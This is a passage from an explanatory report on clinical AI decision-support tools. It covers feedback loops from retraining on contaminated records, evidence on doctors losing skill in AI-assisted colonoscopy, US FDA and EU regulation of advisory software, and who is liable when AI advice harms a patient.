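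At the pace of the Kenyan trial, enrolling 36,000 patients would take under a year, but enrolling 139,000 would take more than three years, and Penda would almost certainly have replaced the model by then. A trial that relied on routine records could go much faster. During the 2025 rollout, patients who had consented to research made over 40,000 eligible visits in 11 weeks, so Penda could reach 139,000 in about nine months. But it would be hard to find out what happened to the patients, since most of those in the rollout never answered the follow-up call. A country with good national records of hospital admissions and deaths could avoid that problem.

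Researchers could also test LLM advisers where bad outcomes are more common. In a hospital like those in Taiwan, where about 4.3% of patients die within 90 days, a trial with the same allowances would need only about 16,000 patients to detect a one-quarter fall in deaths. Such a trial could finish while its model was still in use, but a good result on a hospital ward would not show that the same adviser helps a clinical officer treating outpatients with coughs and fevers.

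## What early use does to the tool and to doctors' skills

A trial tests a tool for a few months, but a clinic may use it for years, and both the tool and the doctors can change in that time. Supporters of early release expect the tool to improve. *Safe AI for health and beyond* (2023) argues that if developers monitor incoming data and update the model to match, the system "remains safe and becomes more effective with time". That depends on the data, and data from a clinic that already uses the tool can be badly misleading.

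### Locked and adaptive models

A locked model stays fixed after release, so it doesn't improve however many patients it advises on. Its developer can choose to train a new version on data from those patients. An adaptive model changes as new data arrive, either continuously or in batches.

Most medical models have been locked, meaning they are not updated after release. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) reports that researchers usually trained a model once, on the largest dataset they could get, and assumed it was fit for release. The review describes a model that predicted flu from Google searches. It worked well at first, but people's search habits changed and, without an update, it began to overestimate flu. Hospitals change too, as they adopt new drugs, guidelines and laboratory tests, so never updating a medical model is also risky.

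AI Consult improved because Penda's staff changed it in response to clinicians' complaints. The case that use improves a tool is strongest when, as at Penda, a person judges each complaint before acting on it. It is weaker when a developer feeds clinic records straight back into the model.

### What clinicians' responses can teach a model

A developer might retrain the tool on three kinds of data from a clinic: which advice clinicians rejected, which diagnoses they recorded, and what later happened to the patients.

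When a clinician rejects advice, that does not reliably show the advice was bad. Clinicians in the Kenyan trial often disregarded valid alerts, so a developer who trained the model to avoid rejection would teach it to withhold much of its good advice. The model might also learn to agree with whatever the clinician had already written, because clinicians rarely reject their own opinion. A model trained this way could stop flagging unnecessary antibiotics because clinicians like to prescribe them.

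Recorded diagnoses look more reliable, but doctors who follow wrong advice record it as the truth. Suppose 200 breathless patients have heart failure, and the tool tells doctors that 40 of them have pneumonia. The doctors correct 20 of these mistakes and accept the other 20. The record now lists heart failure for 180 patients and pneumonia for 20. A developer who scores the tool against the record will count 20 mistakes when it made 40. If the developer also retrains the tool on the record, those 20 patients become examples of pneumonia, and the tool is more likely to make the same mistake with the next patient like them. (The example generously assumes that doctors misdiagnose nobody on their own.)

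In 2020, George Adam and colleagues found that a model can degrade when developers retrain it on data that its own predictions have influenced. *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running such models in health care, also says that retraining can amplify errors and produce more false positives. But it describes feedback from patients' outcomes and clinicians' decisions as critical to improving later versions, so developers can't solve the problem by ignoring that data.

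### When treatment prevents the predicted event

A warning is meant to change a patient's outcome, which complicates learning from outcomes, even though they seem safer to learn from than doctors' opinions because a patient either deteriorates or does not. Suppose a model flags 200 hospital patients and estimates that each has a 40% risk of deteriorating.

1. Under ordinary care, 80 of the 200 would deteriorate, so the model is right.
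2. Doctors see the warnings and treat the patients early, which prevents 40 of the 80 from deteriorating.
3. The record shows that 40 of the 200 deteriorated, a rate of 20%.
4. The developer retrains the model on this record, and the new version puts the risk for such patients at 20%.

The new version underestimates these patients' risk. Its 20% estimate is correct only if they are treated early, and doctors treated the earlier patients early because of the warning. If the hospital sends alerts only for risks above 30%, doctors will get no alert about the next 200 patients of this kind. About 80 of them will then deteriorate, 40 more than with the old version. Retraining on their outcomes may bring the alerts back, and the model could alternate between versions that trigger alerts and versions that don't.

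A locked model avoids this cycle, but a hospital can still misjudge it. The model predicted that 40% of the 200 flagged patients would deteriorate, and only 20% did. Early treatment may have prevented the other cases, which would make an accurate model appear to exaggerate the danger. A useless model could produce the same figures if only 40 of the patients would have deteriorated under ordinary care and early treatment helped none of them. A hospital can't distinguish these two cases using only the flagged patients' records.

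Matthew Lenert and colleagues described this problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), arguing that the better a model and the resulting treatment work, the faster the model will seem to degrade. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients with sepsis will have a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors who see the warning give fluids and hydrocortisone. If these prevent the fall, clinicians lose trust in the model, and the hospital may drop a tool that was helping.

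A simulation that Akhil Vaid and colleagues published in 2023 suggests that the effect could be large. They used the records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems, and varied how often clinicians followed a model's predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. At a fixed sensitivity of 90%, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. A model for predicting death also did worse if they trained it after the hospital had begun using a different model, which predicted kidney injury, so using one tool can contaminate the data for training another.

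### Self-fulfilling predictions

A warning usually leads doctors to do more for a patient, but a prediction that treatment is hopeless leads them to do less. The patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction.

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body when the lungs fail. ECMO is scarce and risky, so a hospital might reasonably reserve it for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. In their hypothetical case, a model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 estimates a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The doctors withhold ECMO, and the patient dies. The same happens to other transplant patients over the next five years. When the developer retrains the model, it estimates a 0% chance of survival for such patients. ECMO may have improved enough in the meantime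 to save some of them, but the hospital would never find out.

In 2025, Wouter van Amsterdam, who also worked on that paper, and other colleagues proved mathematically that a model can harm patients and still separate those who do well from those who do badly as accurately after release as before. In one of their examples, a model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so doctors spare them radiotherapy. If fast-growing tumours respond best to radiation, these patients lose the most from that decision, but they still die sooner, as predicted.

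Van Amsterdam's group also showed that a model is useless for choosing treatments if its predicted risks match the recorded outcomes both before and after release. If doctors had used it to improve anyone's treatment, the outcomes would no longer have matched the predictions. A hospital that checks only whether predictions match outcomes could therefore approve the harmful ECMO model and reject the helpful sepsis model.

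Because doctors can reject the model's advice, some of its mistakes could still be discovered. If doctors occasionally put a transplant patient on ECMO against the model's advice, any survivors would show that its predictions for them were too pessimistic. But doctors would probably make exceptions for the patients who looked strongest, so those results would reveal little about whether the other patients could have survived.

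Nobody knows how often any of this happens in hospitals. The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence consists mostly of simulations and invented cases. The 2018 review noted that such feedback loops had appeared in predictive policing but had not yet been observed in health care. This may be because so few hospitals retrained their models.

### How to get cleaner data

The most reliable remedy is a comparison group whose doctors don't see the advice. Suppose the model flags 2,000 patients like those in the earlier example, and the hospital randomly withholds the alert for 200 of them. About 80 of those 200 (40%) will deteriorate, compared with 360 of the other 1,800 (20%). The hospital then knows that the model's 40% estimate was right and that acting on its alerts halves the risk. It can also retrain the model on the 200 without teaching it that sick patients are safe.

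About 40 of those 80 patients deteriorated because their doctors got no alert. Withholding alerts is easy to defend while nobody knows whether they help, since any trial does the same, but much harder once the hospital knows they do. A silent trial before release gives the same kind of data without taking help away from anyone, though the data will go out of date. Balcarcel and colleagues favour trials that randomise whole units, hospitals or teams, but warn that patients and practices may change so much during the years a trial takes that the model is out of date by the end.

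Independent labels deal with the problem of doctors recording the tool's mistakes as the truth. An expert panel could diagnose a sample of patients without seeing the tool's advice, or the developer could use a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the heart failure example, an ultrasound scan of every patient's heart would have exposed most of the 20 accepted mistakes. Scanning only the patients whose doctors already suspected heart failure would have missed them.

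Developers can also build the treatment into the model, so that it estimates each patient's risk with the treatment and without it. For the patients in the earlier example, it would give 20% and 40%. Balcarcel and colleagues consider this a fundamental improvement, but such models ideally need data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, developers have to assume that they know every important reason why doctors treated some patients and not others, and that assumption is rarely safe.

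Scheduled updates are safer than continuous ones because someone can compare the new version with the old on clean data before any patient depends on it. If a model changes every night, nobody has time to make that comparison, and a hospital that found a fault might not know which version had advised which patient. Regulators have begun to write rules for planned updates. Even with scheduled updates, though, a developer who retrains a model on contaminated records and tests it on more of the same will repeat the mistake each time.

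### Whether doctors lose skill

Most of the evidence on doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, the software raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

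In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

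All the endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result. Perhaps they had got used to waiting for the software to draw a box. An eye-tracking study found that endoscopists' eyes travel a shorter distance over the screen when the software is running. Anyone who kept that habit with the software off would miss things at the edges.

The study wasn't randomised, so other explanations are possible. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Tired or hurried endoscopists might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had been exposed to AI. The endoscopists also used AI for 734 of those 1,382 patients, and if they tended to use it for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without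 it would have had fewer to find. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, which make a large difference to the number of adenomas, but it may have missed other differences between the patients.

The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall occurred in several centres and among most endoscopists, which they took as a sign of a real change in behaviour. They were surprised that it was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. That pattern is weak evidence of lost skill, because a centre with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will tend to have a lower rate in the next, with or without AI.

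A Norwegian trial of 13 endoscopists and 5,013 colonoscopies found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, June 2026). Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

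| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group found more polyps while the software was running. In the last phase, after adjustment for differences between patients, their odds of finding a polyp were about the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Their unadjusted rate in that phase, 36.3%, was higher than at the start, but their patients were also older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. The experienced group's odds barely changed (0.93, 0.76 to 1.12).

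This trial does not refute the Polish study, because the Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using the software altogether, while the Polish ones were switching between examinations with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. Even if so, most clinics that buy an adviser intend to keep it, so their doctors will be in the same situation as the Polish endoscopists. The Norwegian trial also ignored polyps under 5 mm, and an inattentive endoscopist could miss many of these without affecting the result. With only six experienced endoscopists, the trial could not rule out a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

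In a third study, Okumura and colleagues (2026) found that detection without AI held steady for three years after a centre introduced the software. Pedersen's group points out that endoscopists may improve naturally in that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

Even if the Polish result is right, patients could still be better off with the software. If it raises the detection rate by 14.4 points when it is on, as in the randomised trial, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, a centre gains overall as long as it uses AI in at least 30% of examinations. The Polish centres used it in 53%. But the experienced endoscopists in Norway gained nothing from the software, so for doctors like them no benefit would offset any loss of skill.

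### Skills that trainees never acquire

An endoscopist who has done 2,000 colonoscopies may regain any skill lost while using the software, but a trainee who has always worked with it may never acquire that skill, a problem educators call never-skilling.

Ron Keren, Bimal Desai and Dan West of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia raised this concern in *No Struggle, No Mastery*, a 2026 viewpoint in *JAMA*. Desai explains their reasoning in an interview with Joseph in *Designing for Health*, arguing that doctors master a problem only by working through it themselves. Recognising asthma in a child isn't hard, he says, but noticing that a child who seems to have asthma has something else is, and doctors learn this by treating many children and sometimes being wrong. Joseph, also a paediatrician, recalls a family doctor who heard loud wheezing in a small child and feared that the child would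 need a breathing tube. Joseph was less worried because he knew that the dangerous sign would have been silence, which means that hardly any air is moving.

If software always lists the possible causes of a patient's symptoms, trainees learn to review a list and may never learn to make one. With chest pain, for example, the doctor's first task is to think of possibilities other than acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) cites a study of 42.6 million US emergency department visits for chest pain, of which only 5.1% ended in that diagnosis.

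Cottingham (2026) describes a related risk, which Liu and colleagues call a calibration deficit. Learners who always work with AI may not discover when to trust its answers and when to verify them. For a tool that only advises, this could matter more than losing any particular piece of knowledge, because the arrangement relies on doctors to judge when its answers need checking.

The evidence for never-skilling is thin, and one study found the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In their first 1,000 independent examinations without AI, the AI-trained endoscopists found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained group also spent about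 a minute longer inspecting the bowel, possibly because they had learned to look carefully from frequent alerts during training.

The study covered 6,000 patients but only six endoscopists, who were not randomly assigned to their training. One unusually good endoscopist among the three could account for much of the difference. The result is still plausible, because the software marks a polyp on the screen while the trainee is looking at the same spot, so she immediately sees what she overlooked. If a chatbot supplies a diagnosis before she has thought of one, she doesn't get this kind of correction because she hasn't made an attempt of her own.

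Advice can therefore teach if it comes after the doctor's own attempt. Clinicians with AI Consult triggered fewer red alerts as the rollout went on, which may be a sign of learning, but they may also have learned to write notes that avoided alerts. ACCME's *When the Algorithm Teaches* (2026) summarises an article by Graham McMahon, who heads the US body that accredits doctors' continuing education. He sees promise in advice that teaches doctors about the patient they are treating, but warns that fluent answers can create an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which doctors think they understand more than they do.

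Desai's group proposes "commit, then compare", in which trainees state their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. A speaker interviewed by the AAMC, the association of US medical schools, goes further and would prefer tools that only criticise trainees' answers and never give their own. Desai's group also suggests AI-free zones for trainees. These ideas are sensible, but Desai says no evidence yet shows they are the best approach.

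### How a loss of skill weakens the doctor's check

Doctors have given up skills before without much harm. Desai's examples are working out which vaccinations a child is due and writing a prescription on paper, which computers now do faster and more accurately. He doesn't claim to know which other skills doctors can safely hand over. But because an advisory tool leaves the decision to doctors, they have to keep at least the skills they need to recognise its mistakes.

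The doctor in the break-even example reached 86.6% accuracy with a tool that was right for 85% of patients. Her accuracy with the tool fell to 84.8% once her unaided accuracy had dropped from 80% to 76%. If she also becomes worse at spotting bad advice and follows 45% of it instead of 30%, she reaches 83.1%. Her veto used to make care slightly better than the tool alone, but now makes it worse, even though the tool has not changed.

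Someone who compared the doctor with the tool at that point could reasonably agree with Emanuel's group that patients would do better without her veto. But the tool would look better partly because using it had weakened her skills, and it would still be wrong about 15% of patients. If the hospital then removed her, nobody would catch any of those mistakes, and if it later lost access to the tool, it would have to fall back on a doctor worse than the one it started with.

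Loss of skill also makes the tool harder to improve. Developers rely on doctors to correct wrong diagnoses in the record, and less skilled doctors will leave more of them uncorrected. If the developer retrains the tool on those records, the tool will make errors more often or with higher confidence, and doctors will be less able to notice them.

Randomly withholding the tool's advice, which gives the developer clean data, would also show how well doctors still work alone. By the formula used earlier for trials, an endoscopy department would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI in each of two periods to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland. A single endoscopist might need years to do that many, so a department could find that its doctors were getting worse overall but be unable to tell which ones.

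## Who answers for bad advice and what the law requires

When a doctor follows bad advice from software and a patient is harmed, the patient could blame the doctor, the hospital that bought the software or the company that made it. Regulators decide what the company must show before it sells a tool, and courts decide who pays after something goes wrong. In the United States, calling a tool "advisory" can exempt it from the regulator's review. It also lets the company argue in court that a doctor made the final decision.

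### When advice is exempt from US device law

The FDA regulates much medical software as a device, and the maker of a device that poses more than a low risk usually needs the agency's permission to sell it. In December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on the exemption, software escapes device law only if it meets all four of these conditions:

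1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as a patient's record, clinical guidelines or published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that she can rely mainly on her own judgment.

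A simple drug warning can meet all four criteria. The FDA (2026) gives the example of a warning that a patient with asthma should not receive a non-selective beta-blocker, a heart drug that can narrow the airways. The software compares the patient's record with published drug information, and the doctor can look up the same information before deciding.

A sepsis alarm does not qualify, even if it uses only the patient's record. The FDA regards such an alarm as a specific diagnosis or instruction, and expects that a doctor facing an emergency won't have time to check its basis. Mammography software and the Taiwanese electrocardiogram alert would not qualify either, because they analyse images or signals.

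One product can have some functions that the FDA regulates as medical devices and others that it exempts. AI Consult operates in Kenya, outside the FDA's jurisdiction, but it illustrates the distinction. Its advice to stop a child's metronidazole resembles the agency's exempt examples, while its alert that an infant needed oxygen would count as a device function because the decision was urgent.

None of the four conditions sets a minimum accuracy. The FDA recommends that makers describe their data and validation studies to clinicians, but it doesn't review an exempt tool before doctors start using it. A hospital that buys such a tool may be the first outside organization able to check how often it is wrong.

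### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance, and on 29 January it reissued the new version with a minor correction. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said he wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size.

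The biggest change concerns software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list. In 2022 the FDA treated such software as a device. It now chooses not to enforce the device rules for it ("enforcement discretion"), provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. MYCIN did much the same in the 1970s, although its advice on meningitis would probably be too urgent to qualify.

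According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), single-answer software can now fall outside the device definition. Under the FDA's narrower wording, such software still fails the condition about supporting judgment, but the agency declines to act. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA could therefore reverse that decision later.

Covington (2026), another law firm, notes that the FDA never defines "clinically appropriate". The software's maker therefore has to judge in advance when a single answer is justified. This could matter a great deal to patients, because software that has correctly ruled out every diagnosis except pneumonia looks the same on the screen as software that has overlooked heart failure.

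The FDA also relaxed its position on risk scores. It will tolerate software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But if the same software predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours, the device rules apply. The agency gives no cut-off between these cases.

Makers may also explain their software in less detail than before. The FDA now recommends a summary suited to clinicians, with the most useful information first to avoid overloading them. This is sensible up to a point, because a busy doctor won't read a long technical document. Gonzalez and Newberger add that it suits companies that want to protect trade secrets.

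The FDA kept its warning that automation bias can lead to errors of commission and omission, and that the bias grows in urgent situations because clinicians cannot properly consider other information. Cooley objects that the agency supports this with a single aeronautics article from 2004. Experiments on clinicians now provide much better evidence for the bias itself, but they have not clearly shown how much time pressure adds to it.

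Observers disagree about how far the new guidance goes. Covington does not see it as fundamental deregulation. DocNotes (2026), a personal blog, argues that the guidance meaningfully expands what software can do without FDA oversight. Gonzalez and Newberger, who think the FDA was once too strict with low-risk software, wonder whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety.

Very little has changed for image readers and emergency alarms, but tools that suggest one diagnosis in an ordinary consultation now have much more regulatory freedom. It is unclear whether LLMs can benefit, because the FDA does not explain how a chatbot for doctors could meet the conditions. A doctor can read the guideline an LLM cites but can't see how the model arrived at its answer.

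### Whether the chance to check protects patients

The exemption depends on whether clinicians can check a recommendation. It does not depend on whether they do.

In an invented example, a tool gives wrong advice about 50 of 1,000 patients. Doctors catch 60% of the errors when they check the basis of the advice and none when they don't. If they check every time, they catch 30 errors. If they check for only one patient in five, they catch about 6 and miss about 44, even though the software has met the same legal condition in both cases.

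In its examples of exempt software, the FDA assumes that the clinician has "sufficient time and training" to understand the evidence. It judges whether there is enough time by how urgent the patient's condition is. But clinicians as busy as those in Nairobi may lack the time even for routine advice, and doctors asking about matters outside their specialty may lack the training.

Showing the basis for the advice still has some value, even if doctors don't read the explanation during each visit. A hospital pharmacist could check the sources behind a drug warning once, on behalf of every doctor who will see it. After an accident, an investigator could find out whether the software had used an outdated guideline.

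The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to show that clinicians can review the advice. Developers could include a few deliberate mistakes in such a test and count how many the clinicians catch. That would be much better evidence of protection against bad advice than a well-written explanation, but the FDA doesn't require it, and the maker of an exempt tool doesn't have to send the agency any test results.

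### Approving updates in advance

The maker of software that does count as a device normally needs a new FDA review before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A model that needs retraining every few months would often be awaiting review. In 2022 Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans, which let the FDA approve planned updates together with the device.

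The procedure works like this:

1. The maker lists the changes it intends to make, such as retraining a mammography model on images from new scanners.
2. It describes how it will collect data and test each new version, and what results the version must achieve.
3. It assesses the risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control them.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
5. The maker can then release any version that follows the plan and passes the tests. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

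A plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining twice a year, as long as each version finds at least 80% of cases and flags no more than 10% of patients without sepsis. This gives hospitals some protection against an update that makes the model worse, but how much depends on the test data. If the maker tests new versions on records that the model's own alerts have influenced, the FDA will have approved a misleading test in advance.

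The maker of a medical tool built on an LLM often doesn't control the model inside it. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) notes that an outside supplier may update its technology after the device is on sale. When researchers repeated a question about a patient with chest pain using a later version of GPT-4, the advice changed. A maker can ask its supplier to keep one version available, but this works only until the supplier retires that version.

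### The FDA's ideas for generative AI and the AMA's proposals

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. The agency suggests judging risk on two scales, how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The physician-style assessment mentioned earlier would start with benchmark tests, followed by confirmation in clinical use, which could range from a silent trial to a full clinical study depending on the risk.

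Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This resembles the argument for releasing tools early and learning from their use. The approach would protect patients only if someone can detect harm quickly and withdraw the tool. The long time that computer-aided detection remained in use in mammography shows that this cannot be assumed.

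The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI sets no rules. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) says that the FDA's approach would almost certainly need new legislation. It also notes that the FDA's paper drops the agency's old distinction between locked and adaptive models and mentions clinical decision support only in a footnote. Because the FDA's paper is about devices, it offers no new safeguard for software that is already exempt from device regulation.

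Comments on the FDA's framework closed on 19 October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to leave out software that does not legally count as a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that organisations representing hospitals and doctors want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because a tool's maker is best placed to evaluate it.

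The AMA called for oversight in proportion to risk. It set out its thinking more fully on 13 October, in a framework for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out clinical tasks with some independence. Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, quotes its main principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". The AMA wants those who introduce such software to settle four matters:

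- what clinical task the AI performs, for which patients and in what setting
- what evidence shows that it can do the task, and what happens if it fails
- what it may do, and who oversees it
- who is accountable for its risks and results

The framework is not binding and doesn't specify a level of accuracy. Unlike the AMA's earlier list of doctors' lasting responsibilities, it ties the software's role to evidence. It also complements a June 2026 policy, described in TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*, under which the AMA will press for yearly audits of clinical AI tools and extra audits after significant changes to a model, its training data or clinical guidelines.

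### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has no equivalent exemption for software that a doctor can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an independent body before sale. The requirements are stricter if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A tool that an American company can sell without FDA review may therefore need outside approval in Europe.

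The AI Act, an EU law from 2024, adds a second set of duties. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires the device to undergo independent assessment. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations. A separate article requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

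This goes further than the American exemption because it places duties on the hospital as well as the maker. But a doctor who is well aware of automation bias can still miss a wrong diagnosis, as doctors with 20 hours of AI training did in Qazi's trial. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors the overseer must catch.

Hospitals will also have to wait for these protections. The high-risk duties for medical devices were due to apply on 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, moved them to 2 August 2028. The delay matters most for tools released early, because those already on sale by the new date will come under the duties only if their makers significantly change the design.

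Companies had hoped for more than a delay. The trade association MedTech Europe had wanted device law to be the only route to compliance. Its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that machinery makers won an exemption from most of the Act's direct requirements, but medical device makers did not. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that a double assessment could cost a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. The estimate comes from a technology industry lobby, but following two overlapping procedures is a real burden.

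Medical devices therefore remain fully covered by the AI Act for now. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), however, the European Commission can limit the Act's requirements where another law already contains equivalent ones for AI. The Commission has until 2 August 2028, the day the duties begin, to adopt an act clarifying these rules, so some makers may not know exactly what they have to do until very late.

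The UK has no counterpart to the AI Act. Great Britain still regulates medical devices under rules from 2002 that derive from older EU law. These rules normally cover software intended to guide diagnosis or treatment. Much of that software falls into the lowest risk class, for which makers declare their own compliance. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has long planned stricter classes. Since 2024 it has also run AI Airlock, a scheme in which developers test AI devices under its supervision. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules.

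### How doctors can be blamed either way

In most malpractice cases, a patient must show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably competent doctor would have, and that this caused the harm. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this test to doctors' use of AI in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (*JAMA*, 2019). The table shows their predictions for cases in which the patient is harmed.

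| What the software recommends | What the doctor does | Is she likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, which is right for this patient | Rejects it | Yes |
| Standard care, which is wrong for this patient | Follows it | No |
| Unusual care, which is right for this patient | Rejects it | No |
| Unusual care, which is wrong for this patient | Follows it | Yes |

A doctor is legally safest if she gives standard care, whatever the software recommends. She can use the software to catch something she forgot, but she has little legal reason to follow it when it correctly recommends departing from that care for a particular patient. This could change as AI spreads, because once most competent doctors consult a tool, failing to consult it might count as poor care.

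Following AI advice may be less legally risky before a jury than the table suggests. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. Participants were more lenient towards a doctor who followed advice to give standard care than towards one who rejected it. When the software had recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice did not bring the same leniency.

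Doctors seem to face more legal risk when they ignore a correct AI warning. In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in *NEJM AI* in which more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often if an AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. They tended to be more forgiving of the radiologist when told how often the AI was wrong.

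That last finding matters for tools with many false alarms. About six of every seven hospital stays that Epic's second sepsis model flagged did not involve sepsis. A jury would hear about the one true alert a doctor dismissed, but perhaps not about the six false ones. If doctors protect themselves by acting on every alert, patients will get unnecessary tests and antibiotics.

Participants in both experiments read short descriptions. They did not hear expert witnesses or deliberate with other jurors, as they would in a trial. The results show which way people lean, but not how often doctors will lose in court.

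On 9 November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy of seeking laws that protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or who decline its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

Such a law could reasonably provide that rejecting an AI's advice is not negligence in itself. But if it protected every rejection, a doctor who carelessly dismissed a sound warning would escape liability. In the Kenyan trial, experts judged most of the rejections they reviewed to be unjustified. "Defective" is also hard to define, because a tool that is right about 95% of patients may be working as its maker promised even when it is wrong about a particular patient.

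### When hospitals and makers are liable

A hospital usually answers for the negligence of the doctors it employs. It may also be liable for its own carelessness, for instance if it installs a tool without testing it or keeps using one that its records show to be unreliable. A hospital that requires its doctors to use a tool has more control over the risk than they do. The AMA wants such institutions to share the liability, according to Vesti.ru's *Axios*, a Russian summary of Axios's reporting.

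American patients often find it harder to sue the maker. To use product liability law, they must show that the software is a product, which courts have not always accepted. A maker can also argue that it only had to warn the doctor, and that her decision caused the harm. This argument is strongest when the tool is purely advisory. A sales contract may also require the hospital to cover the maker's losses. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha reviewed the case law in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 and found so few decisions on AI that lawyers have to reason mainly from cases about older software.

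The EU is about to make such claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and AI, and applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. An injured patient must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect harmed her, but she doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. It can also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely.

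The directive also weakens a maker's defence that a doctor made the decision. Suppose a tool regularly mistakes heart failure for pneumonia in older patients, a doctor accepts the mistake, and the patient dies. If a court finds the tool defective, the doctor's failure to notice does not reduce what the maker owes the family, although national law may let the maker recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital. A maker can also be liable for harm caused by an update it controls, or by its failure to supply one needed for safety. The directive leaves the doctor's own negligence to national law.

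### Whether the doctor takes the blame for the system

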